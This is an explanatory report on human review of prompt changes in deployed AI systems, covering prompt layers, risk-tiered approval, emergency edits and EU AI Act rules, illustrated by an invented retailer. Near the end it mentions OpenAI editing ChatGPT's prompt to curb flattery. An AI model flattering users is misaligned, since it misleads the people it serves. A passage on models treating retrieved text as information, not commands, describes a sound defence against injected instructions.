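# Human Review of Prompt Changes in Deployed AI Systems

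## Prompts in deployed systems and how they are changed

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a starting text, called the prompt, continues. When a business builds a product on such a model, such as a shop's support chat, the customer types only part of the prompt, and the business and its suppliers provide the rest. The main part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before anything the user writes. Users normally never see it, and it carries over from one conversation to the next. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system prompt as the primary means by which developers turn a general-purpose model into a specific product. Its audit of the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products found that roughly 40% contained at least one instruction that worked against the user's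 interests.

Model-facing instructions are all the text that steers a deployed model: system prompts, templates, tool descriptions, worked examples and stored notes. A prompt change is any edit to this text that reaches live users, whoever or whatever made it. Such an edit doesn't require retraining the model and often doesn't require a new software release, so one person can make it in minutes and alter every conversation that follows. Mandatory review requires a named person to examine and approve a change, either before release or within a set time after an alarm.

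In this invented example, a retailer rents a model from an AI company and runs a support assistant on it. The assistant answers questions about orders, deliveries and returns, looks up parcels, and hands difficult cases to staff. It handles 5,000 conversations a day, of which 100 (2%) lead to a complaint.

### What the model receives on each request

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer types "Where is my parcel?" The retailer's software includes this question in a much longer text, assembled from several layers, and sends that text to the model.

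| Layer | Who controls it | At the invented retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's rules | The company that makes the model | A ban on help with weapons, partly trained into the model and partly sent as text |
| System prompt | The deployer | "You are the support assistant for our shop…" |
| Template | The deployer's engineers | Blanks for the date and the customer's name, which software fills in each time |
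| Tool descriptions | The deployer's engineers, or the tool's supplier | A paragraph on how to look up an order |
| Retrieved text | Whoever writes the documents | The returns page of the help centre |
| Stored notes | The software that saves them from earlier conversations | "Prefers email to phone" |
| User's message | The customer | "Where is my parcel?" |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also counts the message history, the earlier turns of the same conversation. Its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says that a user's message is only a small part of what the model gets.

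The layers can conflict, so providers rank them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, puts "root" rules at the top, which no message can override. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults on matters such as tone that context alone can displace. Tool outputs and quoted documents have no authority of their own. OpenAI's terms can confuse newcomers, because it reserves "system message" for its own text and calls the retailer's text a "developer message", while most other people would call the latter the system prompt.

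Anthropic describes a similar order by comparing the deployer to a business owner who has taken on a worker from a staffing agency. The agency's rules of conduct come first, and within them the worker follows reasonable instructions without asking for reasons. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take its remarks as a forecast of delays. This willingness is useful to a deployer, but it makes quality control harder because the model will usually also follow a mistaken instruction if it looks like something a legitimate business might want.

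Anthropic wants its models to treat instructions in retrieved text, such as documents and search results, as information, never as commands. Editing the retailer's returns page can still change what the assistant tells customers, because the assistant takes its facts from that page.

Several parties write the prompts that a deployed model receives, and they cannot fully see one another's constraints. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call these combined prompts the "prompt stack". OpenAI acknowledges in its own document that developers may not know that its system messages exist. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the published prompt for the model Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could recite rules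 for using it. When asked why, the model replied that software adds blocks for features and tools after the core prompt. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *System prompts* page supports the general point, since the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models and uses others for chats with web search turned on.

A system may also use more than one prompt to answer a question. According to Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a single query in a large company's system often passes through a safety check, followed by steps that classify the request, rewrite it, draft an answer from retrieved documents and format the result. Each step has its own prompt, and someone can edit any of them.

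### Where prompts live and how an edit reaches users

Many teams keep prompts in program code, as text files beside the rest of the software. The practice is visible in public code repositories, where programmers store files of standing instructions for coding assistants. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) examines such files for the editor Cursor. An edit to a prompt stored this way can go through the same process as any other code change. One person proposes it, a colleague reads the differences, automated tests run, and the team deploys a new version of the program. This takes hours or days and leaves a record.

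Other teams store the prompt in a database and edit it through a settings panel. At the invented retailer, a support manager might open an administration page, retype a sentence and press "Save". The system would then use the new prompt for the next customer. Some chat platforms let both an organisation and each account holder save prompts, and the software combines the two.

A prompt registry is a compromise between these arrangements. It stores every version of every prompt with its author and date, and the running service fetches whichever version is labeled "live". Developers release an edit by moving the label to the new version. Badagi and colleagues want prompts versioned for audit, so that a company can recover the prompt version behind any response, including whatever the software filled into the template at the time. Hosted services offer another way to change prompts. Anthropic's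 *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 September 2026 list a new command for creating and updating agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools. The command can be typed or run from a script.

Providers also edit their own layer. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt of its consumer apps, but these updates do not apply to the programming interface that a business such as the retailer would use. According to Willison's records, Claude Haiku 4.5 got a revised prompt on 18 January 2026, three months after its first, with no new version number. Some edits are hurried repairs. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) documents several changes that xAI made to the prompt of its Grok chatbot in one week of July 2025.

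Whatever the route, a team can place checks along it:

- An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test inputs with a way of scoring the responses. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change.
- A gate is a checkpoint that blocks release until the edit meets stated conditions, such as a minimum score on the suite or a named person's approval.
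- A staged rollout sends the new version to a small share of traffic first, then to more. At 5% of traffic the invented retailer would expose 250 conversations a day, and at its usual rate about five of them would draw a complaint, which is not much to learn from.
- An A/B test is an experiment that gives randomly chosen users the old or the new version and compares results.
- Rollback means putting the previous version back into service. It is quick when the old text is at hand. It does nothing for customers who have already acted on a wrong answer.

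Software teams used all of these long before language models. But saving a change in the settings panel skips every check unless somebody has built the checks into the panel.

### Why a prompt edit differs from a code edit

A code edit changes the steps a computer follows, while a prompt edit changes the input to a model, whose responses vary even when the input stays the same. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always takes the most likely token, but Commey notes that outputs may still differ slightly between runs because of the hardware's arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest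 of the response then differs.

Test results can be stable when an identical prompt is repeated but vary when only its whitespace changes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that repeating identical prompts over 180 questions gave the same result, right or wrong, on 178 of them. The study also tested ten variants of each starting prompt, differing only in whitespace, on 240 other questions. The score changed by between -0.4 and +1.7 points on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by between -1.7 and +4.2 points on Phi-4-mini, also a small model. The range for Phi-4-mini runs from about four fewer correct answers to about ten more. The whitespace affected the scores by changing how the software split the text into tokens. Larger models may well be steadier, but a reviewer who sees a test score rise by two points after a rewording has reason to ask how much it moves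 after changes that don't affect the prompt's meaning.

Prompts also lack the tools that catch programming mistakes. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, and stops if the program is malformed. A type checker makes sure that each part of a program receives the kind of data it requires, which prevents errors such as adding a date to a price. If someone deletes a bracket from the retailer's code, the program probably will not build, but if they delete the word "not" from its prompt, the system runs without an error message while the assistant tells customers the opposite of the policy. Badagi and colleagues call prompts "behavioural specifications" and want every prompt change to have its own evaluation run before it ships. That run is the nearest equivalent to a compiler, but it only catches faults that somebody thought to test for.

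Reviewers cannot be sure how a prompt will affect a system's behaviour just by reading it carefully. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. They warn regulators that control over the text does not guarantee control over the behaviour, and this also applies to a company reviewing its own prompt.

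An edit to one part of a system prompt can also affect unrelated behavior, because the model reads the whole prompt on every request. In a well-built program, by contrast, an edit to the refund function should leave the delivery function alone. Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering from retrieved documents with citations, and following instructions. Firmer instructions about output format improved extraction on both models. But when Commey appended a set of generic rules to the user's part of the prompt, Qwen 2.5's passes on the document task fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

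Commey offers this as a local demonstration, and a current frontier model is unlikely to show a drop that large. But the pattern recurs elsewhere. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of software that rewrites prompts automatically, reports that revisions which improve one benchmark frequently fail to carry over to another. It also finds that the failures depend partly on how an edit interacts with the kind of task, so it may be possible to predict some of them. Such damage is called a regression, which means the system got worse at something it did acceptably before the change.

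Better models may partly solve the problem of conflicting instructions. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for its more advanced models, and a shorter prompt has fewer lines that can conflict. But a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also do so when they are badly written. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared that prompt with its predecessor and found that Anthropic had replaced a paragraph of numerical guidance on web searches (one for a simple fact, five to ten for deeper research) with a single sentence asking for as many as the answer needs. Breunig guesses that the model had been taking the numbers too literally.

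### What a reviewer can examine, and when

Reviewers can compare a prompt's old and new wording to look for errors, contradictions and unintended permissions. In output review, they read individual responses or conversations produced under the prompt. In metric review, they judge the change by totals and averages, such as test scores, ratings or complaint rates.

The wording of a prompt change, the reason for it and the data behind it each show something the others miss. Breunig could see from the wording alone that Anthropic had deleted lines meant to discourage over-reliance on Claude, but could only speculate about why, and said the data behind the decision would be worth seeing.

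Review before release can stop a bad edit from reaching anyone, but the reviewer has only test cases or a small trial to work from. Review can also start from a trigger, a monitored condition that makes review compulsory once the service meets it. The reviewer then has real conversations to examine, but some harm has already been done. A trigger can also reveal problems that no edit caused, because a provider may update the model while the prompt stays the same, as Badagi and colleagues warn.

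### Three edits to the retailer's prompt

The invented retailer's staff propose these changes in the same week.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix | "Help customers with orders, delivereis and returns." | "Help customers with orders, deliveries and returns." |
| New refund rule | "Customers may return items within 30 days for a refund." | "Customers may return items within 30 days for a refund. After 30 days, offer store credit." |
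| Limit on response length | (no instruction) | "Keep every response under 60 words." |

The spelling fix changes the prompt's tokens but not its meaning, so the whitespace experiment is a rough guide to its effect. A test score will probably shift somewhat, and could go either up or down.

The refund rule changes what the retailer promises. Its wording is clear, but it doesn't mention faulty goods because the author was thinking of unwanted ones. A customer whose kettle fails on day 40 may therefore be told that the shop can offer only store credit. Companies can be held responsible for such statements. Lin and colleagues recount a case in which a customer service chatbot made up a refund policy, and a tribunal held that the company "did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate." Unlike that company, the retailer would have written the rule itself.

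The length limit applies to all 5,000 conversations a day, though it mentions no product, policy or sum of money and looks like a matter of taste. Anthropic also added a request for brevity to Claude's own prompt in September 2026. "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" fits easily into 60 words, but instructions for returning a faulty kettle, with the address, the deadline and the warning to keep the receipt, may not. The new line gives the model no guidance on which of those details to drop.

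## Which changes need a person's approval

Of the retailer's three edits, the length limit has the widest reach, but it is also the edit a busy manager would be most likely to approve without careful review. A rule for sorting edits must therefore consider how much an edit can affect as well as its subject.

Agent Axiom's *Change Management for Agent Systems* (2026), an online guide for engineers, sorts changes into low, medium and high risk. Its sample policy has a colleague review every change, adds a run of the evaluation suite at medium risk, and adds formal approval and a staged rollout at high risk. A company like the invented retailer could use four levels:

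- Automatic: the evaluation suite runs and the system records the edit, but nobody has to approve it.
- Peer: a colleague other than the author reads the edit in the context of the whole prompt, checks the suite's results and approves.
- Owner: the person who answers for the affected part of the business approves as well, and the edit goes out by staged rollout.
- Senior: a manager with the authority to accept the risk approves as well, taking legal or safety advice where the edit calls for it, and the team tests the rollback before release.

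Peer, owner and senior approval are all mandatory review.

### What raises an edit's level

The number of users matters because a fault in a prompt can recur in many conversations. The invented retailer has 5,000 conversations a day, so an edit that spoils one in a hundred spoils 50 a day, or 150 if staff take three days to notice. The relevant number is how many conversations have answers that the edited line can change. A line about gift-card balances might matter in 20 conversations a day, while the length limit matters in all 5,000.

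The harm a mistake does varies even more. A wrong answer about returns can cost a customer the price of a kettle, while a stiff greeting does little harm. Figures from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, suggest that failed changes tend to be worse than other failures. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, a law firm's summary, quotes the regulator's finding that technology changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of all incidents that firms rated high severity.

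How easily a change can be reversed depends partly on how the system is built. Agent Axiom recommends that teams be able to roll back the prompt, the choice of model and the document collection separately, because withdrawing a whole release to undo one sentence is slow. But some effects outlast any rollback. If the assistant saved notes while a faulty prompt was live, those notes will go into later conversations until somebody deletes them.

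An assistant that can issue refunds or cancel orders may do so by mistake before anyone reads the conversation, whereas if it can only write, someone has a chance to spot the mistake before anything happens. Agent Axiom rates any new power to write to other systems as high-risk, and gives the same rating to a fix that stops a support agent from opening duplicate tickets. That fix changes what the agent does when it can't tell whether its first attempt worked, even though it sounds like a minor cleanup.

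Edits that touch safety, law or politics need a higher level of approval even if they affect few users, because the people who usually edit prompts may not be able to judge them. Suppose the retailer tells its assistant to apologise whenever a customer reports an injury from a product. A support manager would consider this polite and might not realise that a lawyer could read it as an admission of fault. A single answer about an election or a boycott can embarrass the company just as badly, with little change in complaint rates.

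Such lines are easy to overlook in a long prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 system prompts, most of them leaked. They classified about 58% of the words as tools and procedure and about 5% as safety. These shares are rough, since their sorting program got only 35 of 48 sample passages right. They add that a single sentence can still be decisive.

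The highest-rated criterion should set the level. If the retailer added up points instead, the injury line would score low, because it affects few customers and anyone can reverse it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows similar logic for code. Some changes can go live without human review if they pass every check that applies to them, but code covered by financial-reporting rules goes to a person however low its predicted risk.

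### Why short edits can do a lot of damage

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a two-sentence edit that went wrong and was very similar to the retailer's 60-word limit. In April 2026, while preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy, engineers added a line to the system prompt. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. They tested it for several weeks, saw no regressions and shipped it on 16 April. While investigating complaints about quality, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

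A short edit can also make a prompt contradict itself. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. In one change, a developer cut each chunk of code from 400 lines to 150 but left a closing instruction to generate the next 400 lines. In another, "Buy some movies" became "Watch some movies", but the action tag beside it still read "BUY". The team confirmed only 15 such contradictions, or about 1% of the changes. A reviewer would need to see more than the edited line to catch them.

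Test scores aren't enough to decide which changes need approval either. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) points out that an edit can fix some answers and break others while the total hardly changes. It also notes that some apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how researchers score the answers, so a lower score doesn't prove that an edit did harm.

An edit can still reasonably be treated as trivial if it corrects a misspelling without adding, removing or replacing a word, leaves numbers, tags, template blanks and tool names alone, and keeps the suite's score within the range that harmless rewrites produce. Few edits would qualify. In the open-source collection, spelling and grammar corrections made up 4.9% of changes. Formatting made up 7.9%, but it is not always safe, since four of the 15 contradictions involved damage to the prompt's structure, such as a misplaced tag. Rephrasing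 made up another 17.4%. It is meant to preserve the meaning, but a second reader should check that it does.

Agent Axiom is inconsistent about how risky prompt changes are. Its text lists "wording tweaks" as low-risk, so its sample policy requires no evaluation run for them. Its sample code has the better rule, which rates any change that touches a prompt as at least medium-risk.

### Changes that policies miss

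A policy that covers only "edits to the system prompt" will miss several other ways to change an assistant's behaviour. One is to edit a fragment that several prompts share. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that developers often store pieces of a prompt separately. The software joins them when it sends a request. Suppose the retailer keeps a "house style" fragment used by both the chat assistant and a separate step that sorts messages by urgency. Adding "always assume the best" might make the chat a little warmer but also lead the sorter to treat angry messages as routine. The edit should get the highest level of review that any affected prompt would require. Badagi and colleagues would also rerun the tests for every later prompt that depends on the edited one.

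Similarly, engineers wrote Claude Code's length limit because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the limit also reached users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since told its staff to restrict model-specific lines to the model they are meant for.

A model uses a tool's description to decide when to use the tool as well as how. If an engineer changes "use this when the customer gives an order number" to "use this for questions about orders", a retailer's assistant may start asking for order numbers when a customer only wants to know the delivery charge. If an outside supplier writes the description, the supplier may edit it without telling the retailer.

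Changes to settings need the same review as changes to the prompt's text. If the retrieval software fetches three passages from the help centre instead of eight, the exception for faulty goods may no longer reach the model. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that updates to retrieval or to the documents themselves can alter behaviour with no visible change to the product's code. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter waits, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

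Other software can also add text. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) advises companies to assume that interface text, or a header inserted between the user and the model, can change the response.

The largest change a policy can miss is a new model running an unchanged prompt. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial that ran the same prompts on successive Claude models. On one task, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, which could break a program expecting the plain format. One function passed all its tests on Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. The researchers suspected a silent change at the provider, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

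Commey recommends pinning the model where the provider allows it, which means requesting a fixed version so that the model changes only when the deployer chooses. Pinning only delays the change, because providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to Badagi and colleagues. The replacement may also lack controls that the team relied on. Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June 2026, accepts only the default sampling settings. A team that had set the temperature to zero could no longer do so after switching to that model.

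Badagi and colleagues want teams to change one thing at a time. The team first runs the new model with the old prompt, and edits the prompt only once the results are stable. If both change together, a reviewer can't tell which caused a regression. If the provider changes the model without notice, nobody can approve the change in advance, so the retailer has to rely on monitoring. Financial firms have the same problem with their suppliers. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* reports that changes caused over 20% of the incidents at third parties in 2019.

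### Reviewing everything or sorting by risk

The main reason to review every change is that sorting edits by risk means judging them before anyone has examined them. Claude Code's length limit looked like a matter of style, so a risk-based policy could easily have let it through. But a mandatory reviewer probably wouldn't have stopped it either, since weeks of internal testing did not. In the same investigation, Anthropic found a bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning, and that bug had passed multiple human and automated code reviews. A broader set of tests exposed the harm from the length limit, so the case supports running a good evaluation suite on every edit more than having a person read every edit.

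Anthropic's new rules require a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might make the model less capable, they also require a broader suite, a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

Authors may also understate the risk of their own edits. Someone in a hurry has a reason to label a change to a refund rule as a wording change, and records often lack the detail to reveal this. In the open-source projects, only 21.9% of the notes that developers saved with their changes mentioned the prompt edit, and most of those said little more than "update prompts". The remedy is to have software assign the level instead, by looking for changed numbers, negations, tool names and legal terms. A peer can then raise the level, and somebody can recheck a random sample of the automatic edits each month.

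Those who favour sorting changes by how much review they need point first to delay. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which summarises long-running research on how software teams work, reports that approval by an outside board or a senior manager slowed delivery, and it found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed. Slow approval also encouraged teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. But DORA recommends that a peer review each change, so its findings are evidence against approval by outside boards and senior managers, and little evidence against review by a teammate. It also calls treating all changes equally a mistake, which fits a policy of light review for most edits and heavy review for a few.

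The next objection is cost. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which argues for matching review to risk, reports that the author of an average code change at Google spends about 60 minutes getting it through review. Suppose a review costs the invented retailer £50 in staff time. An edit that wrongly gives away £20 in one conversation in a hundred loses £1,000 a day, or £3,000 if nobody notices for three days. Reviewing refund edits then pays for itself if it prevents one such mistake in every 60 edits. A spelling fix is unlikely to cause a comparable loss.

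Reviewers who must approve every change may also stop checking carefully. Many financial firms send major technology changes to an approval board. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes that the FCA examined for 2019, and that some boards had never rejected one. Major changes were also twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Approval rates can be high because the people proposing changes fix problems before the meeting, and the FCA suggested that the boards acted more like flight controllers, coordinating changes without vouching for them. Even so, approval from such a board is weak evidence that anyone found the change safe.

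The largest test of sorting changes by risk is at Meta. Its system uses past incidents to predict how risky each code change is, and by default only the safest 5% of changes written by people can qualify for quicker treatment. For some trusted automated sources, the limit is 50%. By May 2026 the system had reviewed over 535,000 changes. Engineers reversed those changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues caution that this comparison is not a causal estimate, since the system selects low-risk changes. The result suggests that Meta can identify safe code in advance. A retailer that makes eight prompt edits a week has only about 400 a year, probably too few to train such a model, so it has to rely on written rules.

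Which changes need a person's approval depends mostly on how many edits are made. If there are eight a week, a peer can read everything except spelling fixes in about a day. A company that makes hundreds of edits a day has to be much more selective, or reviewers won't have time to review them properly.

### How workload affects reviewers

Newer evidence of overload comes from programming. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company where AI had increased the amount of code to review. At least half the time, 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted and 41% felt pressure to go faster. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the respondents who could compare, 56% found reviewing more draining than before AI-assisted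 coding, and 24% disagreed.

These are self-reports from one company, with a response rate of 9%, and they don't count missed defects. But *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which large changes made reviewers worse at detecting defects, and time pressure led to hasty inspection and approvals with little scrutiny.

Prompt edits are usually shorter than code changes, but the reviewer has to read the surrounding prompt to find contradictions. The chat-assistant prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected averaged 5,630 words, which takes over 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Five one-line edits in one afternoon could mean nearly two hours of reading, unless the reviewer reviews them together or skims.

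AI reviewers can help, but they haven't removed the backlog. Most respondents in the survey thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, yet Newman and colleagues found that those who used it had no less trouble keeping up, possibly because people with more to review are more likely to use AI. Context also matters. Opus 4.7 found the forgetting bug when Anthropic's engineers later gave it the code containing the bug and the related code it needed.

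### Eight edits at the invented retailer

In this invented example, the operations director gives senior approval.

| Edit | Level | Deciding reason | Approver | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "delivereis" | Automatic | No word changes | Nobody | Suite score within its usual range |
| Reword a greeting that the returns emails share | Peer | Low harm, but two prompts use it | A colleague in support | Suite results for both prompts |
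| Reword the description of the order-lookup tool | Peer | The tool only reads data | A second engineer | Cases where the assistant should use the tool and cases where it shouldn't |
| Fetch three help-centre passages instead of eight | Owner | It affects every answer about policy | Help-centre editor, after a peer | Questions whose answers depend on an exception |
| "Keep every response under 60 words." | Owner | It reaches all 5,000 conversations | Head of support, after a peer | Cases that need long answers, then conversations from a staged rollout |
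| Store credit after 30 days | Senior | Legal content and money | Operations director with legal advice, after the returns manager and a peer | The written returns policy and cases about faulty goods |
| Let the assistant issue refunds of up to £50 | Senior | The assistant will act | Operations director, after the finance manager and a peer | Tests for duplicate refunds, a daily spending cap and a working off switch |
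| New model, same prompt | Senior | It can change every answer and every use of a tool | Operations director, after the head of support and a peer | Full suite on both models, a staged rollout and the old model on standby |

Some of these placements are debatable. A manager could argue that changing the length limit needs only a peer's approval, though Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. The level a change needs can also shift over time. Once the assistant can issue refunds, even a small rewording of the refund tool's description needs senior approval, because it may affect when the assistant pays out.

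The retailer should record each prompt's usual level with the prompt, so that a new employee doesn't have to guess. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar suggestion from a workshop discussion in which six participants proposed recording human-review requirements for sensitive or high-impact tasks.

### Emergency edits

An emergency rule lets staff change the prompt first and complete the review afterwards. Suppose the retailer's assistant starts telling customers that a recalled heater is safe to use. The assistant handles about 200 conversations an hour, so waiting until Monday for the operations director to approve a fix would be indefensible.

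The retailer should name the people who may use it, normally whoever is on call, and require a second person to agree by phone or message. They should try the best-tested remedy first. If a recent edit caused the problem, they can roll it back. Otherwise they can switch off the tool involved or send all questions about heaters to staff. New wording should come last because nobody has tested it, but it is sometimes the quickest remedy. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to curb flattery while it prepared to withdraw a model update. Even then, they may be able to run a short evaluation suite in minutes before making the change.

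An emergency edit should expire so that it doesn't become permanent without approval. For the retailer, 24 hours is a sensible limit, and a service that moves large sums of money would need a shorter one. Expiry must not restore the fault, so if nobody has approved the new wording in time, the system should keep sending heater questions to staff and alert the responsible manager.

The timing can follow Meta's "deferred review", in which an author releases a qualifying code change immediately and a person reviews it afterwards. But Meta reserves this for changes that look safe, and an emergency prompt edit is often risky as well as urgent. The retailer should therefore have a peer read the edit within a few hours, and the usual approver for that level should decide within the 24 hours whether to keep, replace or withdraw it. Both need to read real conversations from before and after the edit.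 The team should then add the heater question to the evaluation suite as a test case, as Badagi and colleagues recommend for every production incident.

DORA advises making the ordinary process fast enough to handle emergencies too. If a peer can usually approve an edit in 20 minutes, the retailer will rarely need the exception. The retailer should still count how often people use it. If one manager declares three emergencies in a month, either the ordinary process is too slow or the manager is avoiding it.

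## What laws and standards require

None of the main AI laws and standards in the EU and the US requires a person to approve every prompt change. The EU's AI Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require companies that supply certain high-risk systems to reassess them after a large enough change, which can be a prompt edit. US federal security standards require approval of a prompt change only if the organisation has put prompts on its own list of controlled items. Other rules treat the system prompt as a document to show to an evaluator or a buyer, and contain little about later edits.

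None of these rules requires the invented retailer's four levels of approval, at least while its assistant handles only orders, deliveries and returns.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly according to their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. Ordinary customer support is not a high-risk use.

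In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. *Article 14*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the amended Act, lists both dates.

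Most of the duties fall on the system's "provider", which the Act defines as the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds a tool on a rented model can therefore be a provider, although earlier sections used the word for the company that makes the model.

### When a prompt edit is a "substantial modification"

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of the official online copy of the Act, a "substantial modification" makes a new assessment compulsory, even if the same customer goes on using the system. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three conditions:

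- The change comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
- The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

None of these conditions depends on how the change is made, so a prompt edit can meet them just as a code edit can. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples but doesn't mention prompts. It also describes a lower threshold, since it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, while the article covers only changes that do. A provider can't tell whether an edit meets the article's stricter condition without testing it.

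Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and in June 2026 it was still preparing them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) suggests that official guidelines should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risk. Its own non-binding list includes "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". CERRE is a think tank that received support or comments on this series from members including Apple and Microsoft.

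In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the system's first assessment did not anticipate it.

In a harder version of the example, the department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's settings panel. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may still change. CERRE leaves this case open, and many prompt edits resemble it. The following edits to such a recruitment system's prompt are invented.

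| Edit | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt job title | Probably not | The purpose stays the same, and tests can confirm that the rankings do too |
| "Give extra credit for weekend availability." | Unclear | It may push down applicants who care for relatives or observe a day of rest |
| Delete "Give reasons for each score." | Probably | Recruiters need the reasons to notice a bad ranking |
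| "Also rate current staff for promotion." | Probably | Nobody assessed the system for this purpose |

A provider can prepare for such edits, because the definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. In that assessment, it could state that it expects to adjust the weight given to availability, specify the limits, and describe how it will test for unfair effects. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A broader assessment takes more work at the start but means fewer repeat assessments later.

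Article 43 also has an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider set the permitted changes in advance. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation. An employee's prompt edit doesn't fit that description, so the provider would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned".

A new conformity assessment may also be less burdensome than it sounds. For the uses in Annex III other than biometrics, such as recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so the reviewer will often work for the company that made the edit even where the law requires review. The concept of substantial modification comes from the EU's general guidance on product rules, which doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

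### Edits that make a system high-risk

A prompt edit can also turn an unregulated tool into a high-risk one. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general chat system and sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template that produces a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even though it made no technical changes.

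The invented retailer could do this by accident. A store manager might add "If someone asks about a job, rate their CV from 1 to 10 and forward the best ones." The line might affect only three conversations a day, and tests about parcels and refunds would show no regression, but from December 2027 it would trigger the full set of high-risk duties. Anyone proposing a prompt change should therefore have to state on the retailer's form whether the edit gives the assistant any task in recruitment, credit, education or another listed area. Edits that do should need senior approval. The law is less clear about lighter uses, and CERRE is unsure how to classify a general assistant that personnel staff use only to summarise CVs.

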